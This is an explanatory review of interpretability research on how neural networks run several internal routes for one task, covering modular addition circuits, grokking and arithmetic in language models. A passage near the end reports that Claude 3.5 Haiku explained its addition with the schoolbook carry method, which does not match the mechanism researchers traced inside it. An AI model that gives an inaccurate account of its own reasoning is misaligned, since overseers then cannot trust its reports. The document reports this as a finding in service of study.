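# Parallel algorithms inside one model and inconsistent failures after fine-tuning

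## What a transformer computes and what counts as a separate algorithm

A neural network can contain more than one internal way of doing the same task. Each one, from the input to its effect on the output, is a route, or "parallel algorithm". Some routes are sound, meaning they give the right answer on every input of the relevant kind. Others are heuristics, simple rules that give the right answer on many inputs but not all.

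Much of the interest in routes comes from the fact that two copies of a model can score almost alike in testing and then fail on different new inputs, even when their training runs differed only in some random choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing the random seed alone substantially changed image classifiers' results on corrupted images, and that the effect persisted in larger models trained on more data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the same problem in medical imaging, where it complicates any claim that one model beats another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) gives the usual general explanation, which is that the training objective does not constrain a model's behaviour outside the training data, so several hypotheses remain possible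 there.

A more specific explanation is that each copy contains several alternative routes, and the copies differ in how strongly each route affects the output. The copies would then agree wherever the routes agree, and could differ elsewhere. There is evidence for the separate parts of this explanation. For instance, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) traces errors in balancing parentheses to unreliable components that overshadow reliable ones. But nobody seems to have demonstrated all the parts together in a large language model.

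### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each token position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it.

Each layer has attention heads and an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted mix of what they contain, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current position's residual stream. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed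 vector scaled by the result to the stream. In this section, "component" can mean an attention head, an MLP layer or an MLP neuron. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The description of attention as a sum over heads goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the results of all the heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. The heads in a layer therefore run in parallel, without using each other's outputs.

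### The answer as a sum of contributions

Since components only add to the residual stream, and the unembedding is linear, the final logit of any token splits into parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out for the full architecture. For a token t it comes to

logit(t) = b(t) + c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + cₙ(t)

where b(t) comes straight from the vector of the last input token, and each of the other terms is the output of one component, projected onto the direction that the unembedding assigns to t. Researchers call the method direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) goes one step further and divides each head's term among the input tokens that it drew on, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same division to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute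 to the next token.

Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size, and therefore on every component. If we measure that factor for a given input and hold it fixed, the logit is exactly the sum of the components' terms. But deleting a component may not lower the logit by exactly its term, because the deletion would also change the factor and the inputs to every later component.

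The choice between two candidate answers depends on the margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of its strongest rival. The margin is also a sum of contributions from the model's components, and in this limited sense each contribution works like a vote. In an invented example, one head adds 3 to the correct token and 1 to the rival, a neuron adds 0.5 to the correct token and 2 to the rival, and everything else adds 4 to both. The margin is 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. On another input, the neuron is twice as active and everything else, including the head's contribution, stays the same. The margin becomes 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so the model makes an error.

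An attention head can make wrong continuations more likely as a by-product of making correct ones more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model cannot raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because of the way the head's weights factor.

However, a negative term does not necessarily indicate a competing route. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured the signed contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin interprets most of this opposition as a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping it organised, rather than the output of a rival circuit. The work is a single-author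 preprint and this interpretation may not hold everywhere, but it suggests that a negative contribution is weak evidence for a route until someone shows what the component does across many inputs.

A component is also usually only part of a route. For a toy transformer with two layers, one head per layer, and the attention weights held fixed, Ferrando and colleagues expand the output into four paths: directly from the input to the logits, through the first head, through the second head, and through the first head and then the second. The last path depends on both heads. In real models, a route normally consists of several such paths, and its components may also belong to other routes.

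### Training runs, seeds and tests

Pretraining is the first, general training run, which adjusts all the network's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or manner of response. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices, with each correction stored as the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The low rank restricts the kind of change that training can make to the matrix, but not necessarily how much the model's behaviour changes.

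A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Oskin trained one twelve-layer model eight times, varying only these two things. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A seed can therefore ruin a training run, and an ordinary test will show it. The puzzle is about models like the first five, which score almost the same on that test.

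A pretraining seed affects how the whole network forms, while a fine-tuning seed affects the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Copies that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore begin fine-tuning with the same routes.

An in-distribution test uses new inputs of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as longer sums or scans from a different hospital's machine. Most of the relevant disagreements between copies appear only in out-of-distribution tests.

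### How researchers look for routes

Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour. Four methods for finding circuits recur in the literature.

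Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average or a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. A large drop in performance is evidence that the model needs the component. However, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) warns that the replacement value can put the network in a state it never met in training, in which case part of the drop is an artefact of the ablation. A component may also be active even if ablating it causes no drop, because other components may do the same job.

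Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital city of France is" and on the same sentence about Italy, then insert one head's output from the France run into the Italy run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that output is enough to move the answer at least partway for this pair of prompts, but other components might be able to do the same.

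The distinction between what is necessary for a prediction and what is sufficient for it matters in practice. In Oskin's main model, removing a set of thirteen neurons and attention channels changed the prediction, while a set of eight preserved it with all the others at that position set to zero.

The logit lens is a method that applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to show which tokens would lead if the computation stopped there. It gives a quick view of how an answer forms, but it is only correlational, and early layers may not store information in a form the unembedding can decode well. Rai, Zhou and colleagues note that in the model BLOOM, the leading token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token itself.

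Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether a bracket is still open, from the network's internal activity. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable, but not that later layers use it. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property itself, so careful studies compare its accuracy with its accuracy on random labels.

### Three things called parallel algorithms

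None of these methods settles what makes two routes different algorithms. The neuroscientist David Marr usefully distinguished the function a system computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and the parts that carry out those steps. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction for transformers. On this view, two copies of a model that carry out the same steps with different heads run the same algorithm, so finding different components is not enough to establish a second algorithm. The literature uses "parallel" for three different arrangements.

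Sometimes each route computes part of the answer, and the model combines the parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how an 18-layer language model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, each promoted that word's initial in the right position, so no single path produced the whole acronym. The analysis used a substitute model with more interpretable units in place of the MLP layers. The substitute may use different mechanisms from the original, though tests that perturbed the units generally supported this account.

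Redundant routes compute the same thing, so a model can still produce the same output when one is removed, just as someone with two alarms set for seven still wakes on time if one is taken away. Barez and colleagues give this redundancy as one reason it is hard to prove that any circuit is strictly necessary.

Two rules can give the same answers on the training data and different answers elsewhere. Many people believe that every year divisible by four is a leap year, but the actual calendar rule excludes century years that are not divisible by 400. The two rules give different answers for 2100 but the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so someone who has only checked years in that range has no reason to prefer either.

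Li and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, using training strings that all fit two rules. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that did not nest properly, as in ")(". One cluster of models accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule would, and another rejected most. Network depth and training settings affected the outcome most, but the seed also mattered among models with two or three layers.

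The results so far show different rules in different models, but a small third cluster of models comes closer to showing two rules inside one model. These models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They classified the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. That heuristic gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so the models must have used something better on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a vestigial circuit, which was useful early in training and which the finished model suppresses only on familiar inputs. This mechanism remains a hypothesis, but they support it by noting that one-layer models that end up counting often pass through a phase that resembles the first-symbol rule.

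Of the three arrangements, only rival rules give reason by themselves to expect answers to diverge on new inputs. Components that split a task still get new inputs right if each does its part correctly, just as two friends can total a new bill by adding the pounds and pence separately. Redundant components that compute the same thing also agree on new inputs. If one friend carries the pence wrongly above some amount, that is a rival rule for part of the task. Even with rival rules, two copies of a model will fail on different inputs only if the balance between the rules differs between the copies.

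Redundant routes and rival rules are also easy to confuse. On in-distribution inputs, both look like two routes to the same answer, and ablating either route may change nothing. To tell them apart, a researcher must either find an input on which the two rules give different answers, like the year 2100 in the leap-year example, or work out the steps of each route from the network's weights and activations.

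## Small networks that learn several algorithms for modular addition

The idea that one network can run several algorithms at once comes largely from experiments in which researchers trained small networks to do modular addition and then examined their internal computations. Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12, and three hours after 10 is 1 because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1.

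Modular addition is practical to study because it has only p² possible inputs (3,481 for p = 59), so researchers can check a network's logits on every one. The mathematics is well understood, which makes it easier to recognise an algorithm in a network's weights. A single-layer transformer can learn the task perfectly, so there are few components to examine.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it did so. The algorithm they described, which later authors named the Clock, has three steps.

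1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other on the circle. At frequency 2, each number sits two places on from the last, so the full set of numbers goes round twice.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles. They do this by multiplying coordinates, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Nothing further is necessary for the wrapping around, since a full turn leads back to the same point.
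3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c. The logit of c is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c.

A single circle gives the right answer in principle, but only by a very small margin. With p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Which wrong answers are closest depends on the frequency. At frequency 1 they are the two numbers next to the correct answer, while at frequency 2 they are 29 places away on either side. If the network adds up the scores from several circles, only the correct answer gets the full score from every circle.

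Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Ablating any one of the five greatly increased the network's loss (its measure of prediction error), while ablating everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent. Most MLP neurons worked at only one frequency. So the network ran five copies of the same algorithm in parallel, on mostly separate neurons, and added their outputs.

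McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that the number of frequencies, and so of copies, that a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. They assume that the frequencies are random and that each contributes an equally strong cosine. For p = 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time, roughly seventy times the margin from one frequency.

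### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm depends on multiplying the two inputs, and attention is the part of a one-layer transformer best suited to multiplication. To see what happens when attention cannot multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, held the attention weights constant, so that the attention layer could only add the inputs, and trained the network with p = 59. It still learned the task, but its logits did not fit the Clock formula well.

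The algorithm they found starts from the same circle, then takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points, which requires only addition. The midpoint usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at an angle of w(a+b)/2. The network could therefore determine the answer from that line, except that the midpoint may fall on either side of the centre.

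Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and they are easy for an MLP layer to compute. A standard ReLU neuron passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero, so two such neurons with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. Combinations of absolute values also double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. This turns the half-angle w(a+b)/2 into the angle w(a+b) that the network needs. The logit of candidate c is then approximately proportional to

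|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two inputs, and the second is the Clock formula. If the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is almost at the centre, so that circle contributes almost nothing for any candidate answer.

For instance, if a = 40 and b = 11, then a − b = 29. At frequency 1, w(a−b)/2 = 29π/59, or about 88.5 degrees, and the first factor is 0.027. This copy is at less than 3 percent of its full strength, so a little noise from elsewhere in the network could outweigh it. At frequency 2, the angle is 58π/59, or about 176.9 degrees, and the factor is 0.999. A second copy at frequency 2 would therefore work at almost full strength on the pairs where the first copy is weakest. The second copy would be weak at a difference of 15, where its factor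 is 0.027 and the first copy's is 0.70.

### Several imperfect copies in one network

The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely covered its weak spots in the same way, but its three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. By the formula above, for pairs that differ by 26, the factor for frequency 17 is almost zero, while the factors for frequencies 3 and 44 are 0.53 and 0.34.

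The researchers tested how much the network depended on combining circles by editing its embedding to keep only some of them. With one circle, the network answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. Accuracy was 91.4 percent with the embedding's six largest directions of variation, which have room for three circles, and 100 percent with six circles. Testing the whole network would not have shown that any part was unreliable.

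These copies do not fit neatly into any of the three arrangements from the previous section. They are redundant on most inputs, where each supports the same answer, but each has some inputs on which it cannot distinguish the candidates. On those inputs, a Pizza circle gives a weak answer instead of a confident wrong one, so the copies are not rival rules like the two leap-year rules. A network could lose one copy and still get most questions right, but its errors would cluster at certain differences between the two numbers being added.

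Zhong and colleagues call the other three circles in this network "accompanying pizzas". Each places the numbers on a circle with twice the frequency of a main circle, but contributes to the output at the main circle's frequency and without the absolute value. Its contribution is −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), where w is the main circle's frequency. This helps when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the main circle but works against the correct answer when they are close together, so an accompanying pizza corrects the main circle and could not replace it.

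By the end of training, these corrections hardly mattered. The three main circles reached 99.7 percent accuracy without them, while the three accompanying circles reached only 16.7 percent on their own. (The 91.4 percent figure is lower, presumably because the six largest directions did not coincide with the three main circles.) In a similar network after 600 passes through the training data, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to compensate for weak spots and that training later prunes them, leaving visible traces in the embedding. Li and colleagues suspect similar vestigial circuits in their parenthesis classifiers.

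### What decides between Clock and Pizza

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate. A rate of 0 makes the attention weights constant, a rate of 1 gives ordinary learned attention, and values in between mix the two. They trained many one-layer transformers with different attention rates and widths (the number of entries in the residual stream). They kept only runs that reached 100 percent accuracy on the pairs left out of training, so test accuracy was the same whichever algorithm a network used.

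They classified the networks with two measures. The first is whether the same small change to either input's embedding has the same effect on the logits. It should in a Pizza network, which only adds the two points, but generally not in a Clock network, which multiplies them. The second is how much the correct answer's logit varies with a − b. It should vary this way only in a Pizza network.

Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues explain that extra width strengthens the linear layers relative to attention, because it adds capacity to those layers while each attention weight remains a single number. After several attempts, they even obtained a Pizza network with ordinary attention at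 a width of 1,024.

The two-algorithm account applies only to networks with circular embeddings. About 34 percent of the trained one-layer transformers had them, as did 12 percent or fewer of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study, so even for this task the list of known algorithms is probably incomplete.

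Zhong and colleagues demonstrated several copies of Pizza in one network, but not a network that runs both Clock and Pizza. They say that the gradual change in their measures suggests such hybrids, and that a network could achieve one by using some circles for Clock and others for Pizza. Some later summaries make a stronger claim. McCracken and colleagues, for example, write that Zhong and colleagues showed that the two algorithms can run together in one network.

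### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Two papers from 2025 dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. The papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons that work at one frequency as a group. They start from the finding that most neurons in the first MLP layer receive an input of the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned shifts. If φ equals ψ in each neuron of the group, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps the two points separate. Under these assumptions, a pure Clock, in which the MLP layer receives the finished angle sum, cannot occur.

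They then measured the shifts in hundreds of trained networks with p = 59. Networks with constant attention looked nearly the same as networks with ordinary attention, and the two shifts were usually close to equal in both kinds. They also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to one of its frequency groups, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. This is the strongest evidence for their view because it comes from the network that the original claim was based on.

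McCracken and colleagues describe the networks' method more abstractly, comparing it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer by combining sets from several frequencies. Clock and Pizza would then be two ways of implementing one general method.

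There is still evidence that the two kinds of network differ, some of it in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own appendix. When they applied Zhong and colleagues' measure of symmetry between the two inputs, the averages for the two kinds were clearly different, although individual networks overlapped. They also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention have an extra term in the cosine of w(a+b−c), as the Clock algorithm would produce. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak non-linear layer. In the original experiments, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. When only one circle was left, the Pizza network's accuracy depended on a − b, but the Clock network's did not.

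It seems most plausible that both kinds of network mainly add points on circles, and that learned attention contributes some multiplication. This could count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Marr's distinction between steps and parts was meant to handle this difficulty. The dispute weakens the claim that small changes in design lead to entirely different algorithms. It does not affect the finding about parallel copies, since both sides agree that each network runs separate circuits at several frequencies.

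### Grokking and circuits that exist together

The way these networks learn gives a clearer case of two different routes in one network. Many of them show grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later, and rather suddenly. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the rest was poor and rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

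Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the Clock circuit earlier in training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, which shows how well the Clock circuit works alone. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network can still do by memorising.

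Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the Clock circuit gradually formed and accounted for more of the network's performance on the training pairs, but the test loss stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, the memorising components shrank and the test loss suddenly fell. For thousands of epochs, then, the network contained both a circuit that generalised and one that worked only on the training pairs. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low for most of that time, so the usual test did not reveal the circuit that generalised.

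Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar change in a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three. They pruned the neurons with the smallest incoming weights from a 1,000-neuron network to find the smallest subnetwork that gave the same predictions as the whole.

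Before the network generalised, this subnetwork was large. Afterwards it had only six or eight neurons in each of five runs, which matches the size of two circuits for this task that one can design by hand. The weights of those few neurons grew rapidly around the time of the transition, while those of most other neurons slowly shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. The evidence is mainly that the changes coincide, and they say only that the growth in weights is likely to be the cause. (Other researchers have since tested for competing subnetworks in BERT, a pretrained language model.)

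Merrill and colleagues also warn that the earlier circuit is "not exactly memorizing". In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers on modular addition and modular division. Before grokking, the division network got almost no new questions right. The addition network did better, and its accuracy matched the share of new questions that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped. It had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned to add. A circuit that generalises poorly overall may therefore still be a useful heuristic for some unfamiliar inputs.

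### Why training does not stop at one route

A network keeps learning even after it has a circuit that answers every training example correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The usual training loss falls as the logit of the correct answer rises above the others, and it never quite reaches zero. Training therefore continues to strengthen any circuit that raises the correct logit.

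They illustrate this with a simplified model that contains two ready-made circuits. The generalising circuit gives the correct answer on every input. The memorising circuit gives the correct answer on the training inputs and a confident wrong answer elsewhere. The network's logits are a weighted sum:

logit = w₁ × (generalising circuit) + w₂ × (memorising circuit)

On a training input, each circuit gives the correct answer a score of 1, so the answer's logit is w₁ + w₂. The training loss depends only on this sum, so a small increase in w₁ lowers the loss as much as the same increase in w₂.

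Weight decay favours one circuit over the other by penalising large weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. An inefficient circuit needs larger weights to produce the same logits, so training shifts strength from it to the efficient one. In their account, grokking happens when a network learns the memorising circuit faster but the generalising circuit is more efficient. When they gave the two circuits in their simplified model equal learning speeds, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

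The penalty may shrink the circuit that needs larger weights without removing it. Suppose that the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalising circuit for the same output, and that the penalty on each circuit grows with the square of its output. The penalty for a given total output is then smallest when the generalising circuit produces four fifths of it and the memorising circuit one fifth. On a training input, both circuits support the right answer, so the margin is the whole total. On an unfamiliar input, the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer, and the margin falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the total. The network still answers correctly. In deeper networks, a circuit's output can grow so fast with the size of its weights that the penalty is smallest when one circuit produces all the output. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in their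 model.

The balance also depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the efficiency of a generalising circuit stays the same. There should therefore be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then produced both in experiments.

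- In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a set well below the critical size. This happens even if the smaller set contains no new examples.
- In "semi-grokking", a network trained near the critical size improves late but only partly. One such network reached 83 percent accuracy on new inputs.

Ungrokking is the closest of these experiments to fine-tuning, because further training changes the balance between circuits in an already trained network. Semi-grokking is what we would expect if two circuits of similar strength both affect the answer, so that the one that generalizes determines it for some new inputs but not others.

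Successful predictions like these are better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, and Barez and colleagues still present the competition account in their 2026 survey. But weight decay is probably not the only influence on grokking. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which researchers produced or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation, though they mention an argument that irregularities in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

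Weight decay also does not always push a network towards a single circuit. On the training data, a stronger generalising circuit can do everything the memorising circuit does with a smaller weight norm. Extra Clock or Pizza circles remain useful because each one raises the correct answer's margin over wrong answers that the other circles barely separate from it. Extra Pizza circles also cover input pairs on which another circle is weak. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can solve modular addition with a single frequency, but rarely learn to do so, and only at the edge of the range of training settings tried.

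## How language models add numbers by several routes

The small networks in the previous section learned only modular addition. A language model learns ordinary addition while learning to predict text, and the components that add also serve many other tasks. Several research groups have worked out parts of how such models add. All of them describe parallel computations, but they disagree about what each one computes and whether together they amount to an algorithm.

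### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same example further. Both papers come from Anthropic and use the same kind of substitute model as in the acronym example (DAG), whose interpretable units they call features. To see which addition problems a feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

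One route estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. (The labels are approximate, so it does not matter that 36 and 60 make 96.)

Another route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the pair features to entries in a memorised addition table for one-digit numbers.

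The two routes meet in the late layers, where both support 95. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to the estimate of 92 are 95 and 85, which are 3 and 7 away, so the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer. This method also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

The two-route account is a simplification. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision, and they found that almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers.

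They also explain why the model needs the pair features. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the weighted inputs from those two sums add up to the same total as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also respond to at least one of these, and neither equals 5. A detector for a particular sum therefore needs an intermediate step.

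### Testing the two routes

The traced routes come from the substitute model, so they are only a hypothesis about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by setting groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself to the negative of their normal values.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, while the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the size route but not the last-digit route. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, as we would expect if mainly the estimate remained.

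This is good evidence that the routes are separable, but weaker evidence about the exact arithmetic in each. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although adding last digits of 6 and 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such results.

Text with no explicit sum provided a cleaner test. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The model evidently uses the last-digit route wherever it has to add.

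Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how the model selects the numbers to add.

### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. Its answer gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in a prompt that included this question, they found the same features as before.

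The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but apparently not the one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each skill in training. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to calculate through whatever weight changes improve its predictions. This is one example from one model, but it is enough reason not to rely on a model's own description when deciding which routes it contains.

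### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied individual neurons in four openly available models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In each model, a number below some limit is a single token, so the model must produce the whole answer to a small sum in one step.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the circuit for the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the full model. The score is based on the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, so 0.96 does not mean that 96 percent of the answers stayed correct.

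Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were necessary for Llama3-8B to score high on arithmetic. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. For example, in the subtraction 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

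The researchers listed such patterns by hand and wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, more than it fell on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Removing neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply.

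Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between training steps 23,000 and 143,000 and found that the heuristics of the finished model accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their role accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. Some other heuristics became vestigial, but the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism. This differs from grokking, where a generalising circuit takes over from a memorising one. The analysis starts at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it does not cover what came before.

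The experiments show that many neurons with simple response patterns produce the answer together. It is less clear whether this counts as arithmetic "without algorithms", because an organised method could also use neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. The researchers chose the categories, and dividing neurons into separate categories makes the mechanism look like a collection of separate rules.

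### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent, and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

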